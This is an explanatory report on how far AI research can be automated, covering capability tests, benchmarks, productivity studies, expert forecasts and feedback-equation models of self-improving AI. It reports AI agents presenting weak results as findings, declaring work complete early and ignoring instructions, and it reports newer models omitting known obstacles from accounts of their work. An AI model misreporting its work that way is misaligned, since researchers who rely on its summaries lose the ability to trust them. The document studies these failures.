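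Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, a model was rated High for self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Full automation of AI research belonged to the next level, Critical. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity but not for self-improvement.

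Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests behind the rating:

- **Internal Research Debugging.** The model gets the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause.
- **KernelGen 1P.** The model writes a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on an AI chip. It has to run faster than a reference version and give the same output.
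- **NanoGPT.** The model tries to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite.** The model gives an already trained language model further training to make it better at one task, within a limit on time and compute.
- **MLE-Bench Revised.** The model builds a machine learning system from competition data, and OpenAI scores its predictions on examples it has not seen.

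In the NanoGPT test, Astra cut training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, according to therandomarchivist. Training ran 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's. These were short experiments on a single type of chip, and changes that speed up training for a small model don't always work on a large one.

Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump. He doesn't think the tests alone give a full picture, but he accepts the rating when they are combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. He also notes that some scores went down, and that Astra and Sol score nearly the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. How much of an improvement Astra appears to be therefore depends on the test. None of the five tests requires a model to decide what is worth investigating.

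### Tasks that a program can score

Results from outside the large companies support the same conclusion. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, November 2026) described a system of kernel-writing agents that held first place on three public leaderboards for Nvidia's B200 chip. The agents started with a plain definition of each calculation and no example kernels. One model read an archive of everything that had worked so far and gave each agent a direction to try, and separate software checked whether the results were correct. On 209 problems, the resulting kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions.

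More than a thousand agents ran at once, but the number of reliable measurements the system could make limited the search. A fix that let it evaluate kernels 3.6 times as quickly helped more than extra agents would have. Kernels are also an unusually good case because a test takes moments, whereas an idea for training a large model may need days on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it helped.

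Human researchers still hold the record on a similar training task. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models made 153 attempts to improve the training of a small language model without human help. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record after nearly nine days of work. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Old results can therefore mislead, since a test of GPT-5.5 would have given a poor idea of what Fable 5 could do.

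Agents can also turn a raw language model into a working assistant. In RSI Arena, a test from October 2026, researchers gave ten agents a raw model and a budget for experiments, and all ten succeeded, according to therandomarchivist. GPT-6 Astra trained the best assistant, which closed a median of 76% of the gap between the raw model and a professionally tuned one. Training an assistant well is part of AI research, but the agents had a known method to follow and a finished product to aim at.

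### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, designed a test without an automatic score. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

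The agents did all the engineering without human help. They set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset a complete paper. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that one reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

At the start, the agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, so their ideas were not the main problem. Within the first ten hours, they tested these directions on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and abandoned the directions. A careful researcher would have suspected the data, but the agents presented these weak negative results as findings and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

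Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI tools, and these reviews caught many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, yet one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Both agents had more than half of their money left. They also ignored clear instructions on how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

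Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the study's leaders acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate. They recruited colleagues who disagreed with them, and the team remained divided over whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early conclusion. The distinction matters for forecasts because better scaffolding might fix the second problem.

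To check whether its own scaffolding caused the failures, the team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool, and nearly all the same failures appeared. The rejections seem sound, since the agents' own reviewer agreed with them. It is less clear how long the result will hold, because Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 on Prime Intellect's task, and both models in the study are several releases old by December 2026.

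Epoch AI has since reached a similar conclusion using a test called InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence.

AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who did not know their origin. The company Sakana submitted three to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the bar for acceptance. Another company, Intology, had a paper accepted at a major language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues caution against relying on such results because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because conference reviewing is close to a lottery. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

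### Why self-reports mislead

Many claims about automation rest on people's impressions of how much AI helps them. METR tested such impressions in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

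The measured slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to tools that are now well out of date. The lasting result is the gap between how people believed AI affected their speed and how it actually did. Someone who starts a task with AI may remember how quickly the first draft appeared and forget the hour spent correcting it.

METR tried to update the figure in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) explains that the trial broke down because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Others left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, or ran several agents at once and couldn't say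 how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people.

In the new trial, programmers from the original one took 18% less time with AI and newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the trial were the ones AI would have helped most, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The refusals show that programmers had come to value AI highly, although the programmers of early 2025 had liked it too.

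Staff surveys at AI companies have further problems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of its staff to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

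Here Anthropic was using a survey to show that AI could do less, so the errors don't always favour automation. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for other reasons. Its own tests had shown that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. METR had much closer access to the company for the assessment it published in November 2026.

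It would be better to measure what the research produces. In a METR note from August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to examine whether language models have sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. But AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so public discoveries are an imperfect guide to progress inside those companies.

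To help measure how much AI research has been automated, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking the number of researchers at a company, how they spend their time, and how the company divides its research spending between people and computing. If agents were replacing researchers, a company would probably spend less of its research budget on salaries and more on chips. It could report this split in confidence without revealing what its researchers had discovered.

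### Which stages are automated?

Epoch AI has divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI used the same categories to sort the work its agents do. The table combines OpenAI's description with the results of the independent tests.

| Stage | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
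| **Decide** what to work on | Very little | Set priorities, drop failing projects, allocate computing power |
| **Design** ideas and experiments | Proposes plausible directions | Choose data and comparisons that would settle the question |
| **Build** code and datasets | Writes most of the code at some companies | Specify, review and correct it |
| **Run** training and tests | Launches experiments, watches them and fixes faults | Oversee the largest runs |
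| **Analyse** results | Makes charts, finds patterns, traces errors | Judge what the results mean |
| **Communicate** findings | Drafts whole papers and reports | Make them clear and check that they are honest |

Building is the most automated stage of AI research, and running experiments has changed quickly. In January 2026 OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code, but by August they were also doing much more monitoring and technical troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI could help with the largest training runs, where people often have to intervene while the run is under way.

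Accurate reporting matters more as people delegate more work to AI. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing what they had done. A researcher who delegates a week of experiments and reads only the summary could easily build on a result that the experiments didn't produce.

Deciding what to work on is the least automated stage. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. That may partly reflect habit, since researchers enjoy choosing their own questions and may not ask for help. In a 2025 experiment that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts, but that is easier than finding an idea worth a month's work.

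A newer benchmark, TasteVal, measures judgement about experiments. Performance has recently doubled about every three months when measured by the computing power that experiments need, according to therandomarchivist, but the doubling time is 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. If the slower figure is the better guide, agents will keep improving much faster at coding than at choosing experiments. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

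## Why might the threshold still be decades away?

AI systems are weakest at choosing research questions and judging the answers, and many people who expect a long wait doubt that this will change soon. Others doubt that companies can keep increasing the money and computing power behind recent progress. Others accept that AI will become very capable but expect the results to come slowly. If these arguments are right, they imply quite different delays to the threshold itself.

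### Abilities that AI still lacks

A new researcher at an AI company is far more useful after a year than in the first week, having learned which datasets are unreliable and which kinds of result tend to turn out wrong. A language model doesn't improve with practice like this, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it works. It can read notes on what it did last month, but it has to make sense of them again each time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has put AGI about a decade away, counts this kind of learning among the main things models lack. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel used to expect a wait for the same reason, but changed his mind in November 2026.

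Research judgement may be even harder to acquire. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. A doctoral student argued that more training may not fix this, because most research ideas are mediocre and models tend to learn what is typical in their data. A few ideas are enormously valuable, the student said, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot them.

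AI systems also improve fastest at tasks that companies can score. Companies can reward a model for a correct proof or a faster kernel, but no program can measure whether a research direction was worth six months. Benchmarks have the same bias, because their designers prefer tasks with clear answers. A forecaster who assumes that everything else is improving as fast as benchmark scores will therefore predict too early a date. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" of this kind, in which benchmark results alone don't reliably show how useful a system will be in practice.

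Company data now give some idea of the size of the gap. Google DeepMind has published success rates for AI on real work inside the company, and OpenAI released similar figures in September 2026 and extended them in November. From these, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some difference, because its task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, but that would explain only part of the gap.

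Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't think language models lead to human-level intelligence at all. If he is right, the most important research is inventing a different kind of system. Today's AI could automate the tuning of current methods and still be unable to invent that system, so people would have to do it first, and nobody can extrapolate from METR's chart when they will. Ege Erdil's 2025 case for a several-decade wait also depends partly on abilities that today's systems don't have.

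Even a 33-fold gap alone would not delay the threshold by decades. It is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon on real work doubled every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that horizon doubled only once a year, it would take more than nine years to grow from 16 minutes to one working month. But a few months of data from one company can't establish such a pace.

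An automated researcher also might not need these abilities in the form humans have them. A company could retrain its models every few weeks on their latest work, which would be a crude kind of learning on the job. Experiments that need little compute could make up for some lack of judgement, and old papers contain many ideas that nobody has tried on modern hardware. Faster experiments would also help people look for LeCun's different kind of system. All this would work much less well if the only informative tests needed thousands of chips.

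A scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues to watch for models that can evaluate and rank their own answers, because the shortage of human time would then no longer limit progress. A former employee of one of these companies said that colleagues remembered the objections of two and four years earlier, which had turned out to be false.

Those memories are only weak evidence against the next objection, since the remaining problems may be the hard ones. The list of missing abilities is a good reason to think that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but it doesn't show how long the wait will be. Anyone who concludes that it will last decades must also believe either that ordinary progress can't supply those abilities, as LeCun does, or that progress is about to slow down.

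### Money, power, chips and data

The 2026 report of AI100, a study that assesses the state of AI every five years, credits the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, which means using more computing power and more data. But according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, scaling is now running into limits on both, and developers have turned to reasoning and to spending more compute on each answer.

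Companies cannot triple their spending on training runs every year indefinitely. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2026 and spending triples every year, it would cost $81 billion in 2030 and more than $2 trillion in 2033. Cheaper chips would put off the limit by a few years but not remove it.

The electricity capacity of data centres is expected to grow far more slowly than training compute has. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median AI expert surveyed expected the world's largest class of data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, a 2.6-fold increase in six years. Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and even at threefold it would grow more than 700-fold over the same period. To sustain that pace, more efficient chips would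 have to make up much of the difference, and AI companies would have to put a larger share of the electricity into their biggest training runs.

The International AI Safety Report also lists a shortage of high-quality data and bottlenecks in chip production as factors that could slow progress. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 11 mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. One scientist at an AI company saw data as the only limit and thought it would determine how far self-improvement could go.

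The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He thinks recent gains have come mainly from inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power each time it works on a problem. A company can get much better answers by spending one dollar on each instead of one cent, but another hundredfold increase would bring the cost to $100 for every answer. If Ord is right, progress will soon return to its pre-2024 pace, according to *METR Time Horizons*, though Ryan Greenblatt has disputed Ord's analysis.

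Some evidence suggests that faster spending also lies behind the most recent acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up at Anthropic. They leave open how much of it came from AI. The part due to spending would fade once spending grew more slowly.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from 2024 and 2025. Until then, time horizons had grown at about the same rate as training compute. Reinforcement learning then sped up their growth to about tenfold a year, although compute costs rose no faster than before. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had believed. Companies can't get the same jump from reinforcement learning twice, but they may find another method. A forecast of decades assumes that they won't, or that any new methods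 will bring only small gains.

Companies and governments could also restrict the inputs on purpose. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Forecasts of an early date often leave this possibility out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

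### How limits on inputs split the forecast in two

Some people at AI companies have described their forecasts as having two peaks, one within a few years and another much later. *METR Time Horizons* calls this a bit overstated, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Nobody knows how much effective compute the threshold requires. While effective compute is growing quickly, each year covers a lot of the possible range and so has a fair chance of reaching the threshold. When growth slows, each year covers much less of the range, so the chance per year falls.

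Suppose AI has a 15% chance of reaching the threshold in each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 3% chance in each later year, provided it hasn't reached it already. These made-up figures give a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of reaching it by the end of 2030. If AI hasn't reached it by then, a 3% annual chance takes almost 23 years to add up to a 50% chance, so the median date moves to about 2053.

The median for the whole forecast is 2032, but this is a poor summary because the chance that AI reaches the threshold in that year is only about 1.5%. The median also changes a lot with the chances assigned to the early years, as the table shows. In every row, the chance after 2030 is 3% a year if AI hasn't yet reached the threshold.

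| Chance per year, 2027 to 2030 | Chance by the end of 2030 | Overall median | Median if AI misses the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 2039 | 2053 |
| 15% | 48% | 2032 | 2053 |
| 20% | 59% | 2030 | 2053 |

Two forecasters who put the chance of reaching the threshold at 10% and 20% a year don't disagree much about the next four years, yet their median dates are nine years apart. If the threshold hasn't been reached by the end of 2028, someone who started with the 15% forecast should move the median from 2032 to 2043, even if they have learned nothing else in those two years.

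The fall from 15% to 3% is the part of the example that most needs defending. In Kwa's model, effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year. Assuming every tenfold increase has the same chance of crossing the threshold, growth would have to slow to about 1.7-fold a year for the yearly chance to drop to a fifth. If computing power stopped growing but software kept improving at the fivefold a year that Kwa assumes, the chance would fall only to about 9% a year, and the median after a miss would be 2038. A median of 2053 requires software progress to slow sharply too. It might, because researchers need growing computing power to test their ideas, but there is much less evidence for that than for the limits on money and electricity.

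### Capable systems, slow results

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people put too much weight on what AI can do in principle. A new method has to become a usable product, and then organisations have to change how they work to get much out of it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production around electric motors. On this view, AI will change the economy only as fast as institutions can adapt, however quickly the models improve.

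Economic forecasters broadly agree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with about 2% in official and private baselines. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected growth of around 4%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI to cause about half of the drop. However, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that, with rapid AI progress, advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050.

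Slow adoption is a better argument for a late transformation than for a late threshold. Hospitals and courts may take twenty years to reorganise around AI, but an AI company doesn't have to wait for them before automating its own research. It can give staff a new model on the day training ends, and its managers badly want the gains. Slow adoption would delay the threshold if AI had to learn research skills from use in the wider economy, or if customers paid too little to finance further scaling.

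So far, customers have paid more for AI than forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). People were also using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

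People at AI companies may also produce far more code and experiments without making much faster progress. Naam's figures give this objection some support. It directly affects when AI might reach the threshold, and also how much progress would speed up after automation.

### Which sceptical predictions have failed?

Predictions about specific tests have mostly been too cautious. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like those on the Millennium list, a set of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to validate it formally, but Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt,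 a former Google chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

| Prediction | Who made it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Millennium-type maths problem solved around 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |
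| 33% on a set of hard coding problems by the end of 2030 | Expert panel, late 2025 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Expert panel, spring 2026 | METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Little effect on GDP or employment by now | Most forecasters | Correct so far |

The coding result is less impressive than an error of almost five years suggests. The set had only 15 problems, according to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The leading earlier models had already solved three between them.

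Todd forecasts an early arrival and has an interest in concluding that others' forecasts were too slow, but he also reports his own errors. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 94% by September 2026. He attributes his underestimate partly to having assumed a pace halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

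The broader sceptical claims still stand. AI has not transformed the economy, and models still fail too often on ordinary research requests inside AI companies to be left unsupervised for long. No test so far could have refuted Karpathy's estimate of a decade or LeCun's claim about language models. A sceptic who said in 2024 that AI would soon stop improving at mathematics and coding was wrong, but one who said that AI could master those subjects and still be unable to run a research programme has not yet been proved wrong.

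### What specialists expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest survey of AI researchers four times. In the latest round, 1,580 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023 estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median date was 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

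The date for machines that could take over every occupation was much later, at 2098. The 2023 survey also had a large gap between the two dates, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

In a more recent survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a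 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Headlines tend to drop the condition. Counting the possibility that AGI never comes this century, the experts' combined answers give it an even chance of arriving by around 2057. The experts were also forecasting what a panel will say, not directly what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute has had to revise an earlier report that blurred this distinction, an error that titotal explained at length.

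The same experts gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so they expected it to double about once every 23 months. METR's horizons have doubled every seven months or faster since 2019. Such an abrupt slowdown is possible, but the data up to May 2026 showed no sign of it, and the 3-hour result arrived before the survey closed. This makes the panel's 2050 date look too late, although that date also depends on occupations and costs that have little to do with METR's tasks.

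Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect earlier dates. In July 2026, about 1,800 of them gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", and about 1,900 gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The later milestone requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
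| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including a robot | 2032 |

The research-automation threshold is different from all of these milestones and should come before most of them. A company could automate its research with a system that costs ten times as much as its staff, does legal work poorly and can't do physical tasks. Such a system would meet almost none of the definitions in the table. How much earlier the threshold comes depends on the speed of takeoff. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can consistently put the threshold in 2030 and AGI in 2050.

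People who forecast a milestone close to the threshold give earlier dates than the surveys in the table, but they are also a different and much smaller group. Lifland and colleagues all thought in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50%. The surveys all predate the METR report that prompted these forecasts.

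Interviews better explain why specialists disagree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people in August and September 2025 and spoke to the 25 who agreed, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but sixteen doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

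Either group could be biased. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Company researchers see new models first, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. The definitions were also loose. Field and colleagues counted any AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, a standard that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had arguably met by late 2026 without coming near the threshold.

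In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration was most likely in the further training and other improvements developers add to a finished model, and unlikely in the amount of physical computing power. METR treats the figures as only suggestive, because the study had 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

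The participants then said how various test results would change their forecasts. Better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks would hardly matter, because many participants already expected them by 2027. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median forecast would rise to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. The groups disagreed again about what would follow from stronger evidence, such as a panel of specialists agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters still doubted it.

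## Once AI research is automated, would progress speed up or stall?

A company that automated its AI research would quickly have far more researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that it could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make progress much faster than it is today. Progress might then keep accelerating, because better AI does better research, or slow down again, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Most work on this question assumes a fixed number of chips.

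### The feedback equation

Most models of the feedback start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given number of chips, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. At λ = 0.5, for example, four times as much effort makes progress twice as fast. As in the AI Futures Model, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same effort improves software half as fast once the software is twice as good.

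As long as people do the research, E depends mainly on hiring. After full automation it depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Putting E = kA into the equation, where k is another constant, gives

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Progress now accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1, each doubling of effort improves the software enough to more than double effort again.

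Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Time for 5 doublings | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| Time for 10 doublings | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
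| Time for 20 doublings | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |

With λ at 1.2, the doubling times add up to at most 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the equation implies that software would become infinitely good in less than four years. Nobody expects that, and physical limits must push r below 1 at some point. But the equation would matter even if it held only for a while, because the twentieth doubling would take 13 days. With λ at 0.8, software never stops improving, but the twentieth doubling takes about seven years.

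Two loops with the same r can run at very different speeds. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. An r of 1.2 could also come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. Each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last, and the doubling times would total seven and a half years.

Even if r is below 1, there could still be a burst of rapid progress, because automation also brings a one-off increase in effort. Suppose λ is 0.8 and effort rises tenfold on the day the company automates its research. The first doubling then takes about four weeks instead of six months. Later doublings take longer, but the first 13 take 32 months in total, compared with six and a half years at a steady six months each. After that, a doubling takes about six months again.

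### Estimates of r

Forecasters estimate r from the years when people did the research. Software improved at a fairly steady rate although research effort kept growing, so the extra effort must have roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of software, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

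Eth and Davidson compared rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in research effort, measured by the number of human researchers. Software had probably grown faster, which puts r above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but caution that the data are limited and the models simplified. Such figures have wide uncertainty ranges, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for one estimate.

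Nobody knows either growth rate well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort has tripled every year, and they list published estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. Some of these cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and others cover the whole process of building a model. Dividing each by the assumed growth in effort gives very different values of r:

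| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The value of r also depends on how effort is defined. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If software efficiency triples while staff doubles, counting only people gives an r of 1.6. If effort includes chips and therefore triples, r is 1. Eth and Davidson counted people, so they may have credited researchers with progress that extra chips made possible.

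### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

A company could run more automated researchers each month, but they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine how much this would hold them back. One common way to model it is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists have long used to combine labour and machinery:

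research effort = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is human or automated research labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute matters. With γ at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour produces only ten times as much research effort. The loop now accelerates only if (1 − γ) × r is above 1. An r of 1.4 is enough if γ is below 0.29, but if γ is 0.5, r has to be above 2.

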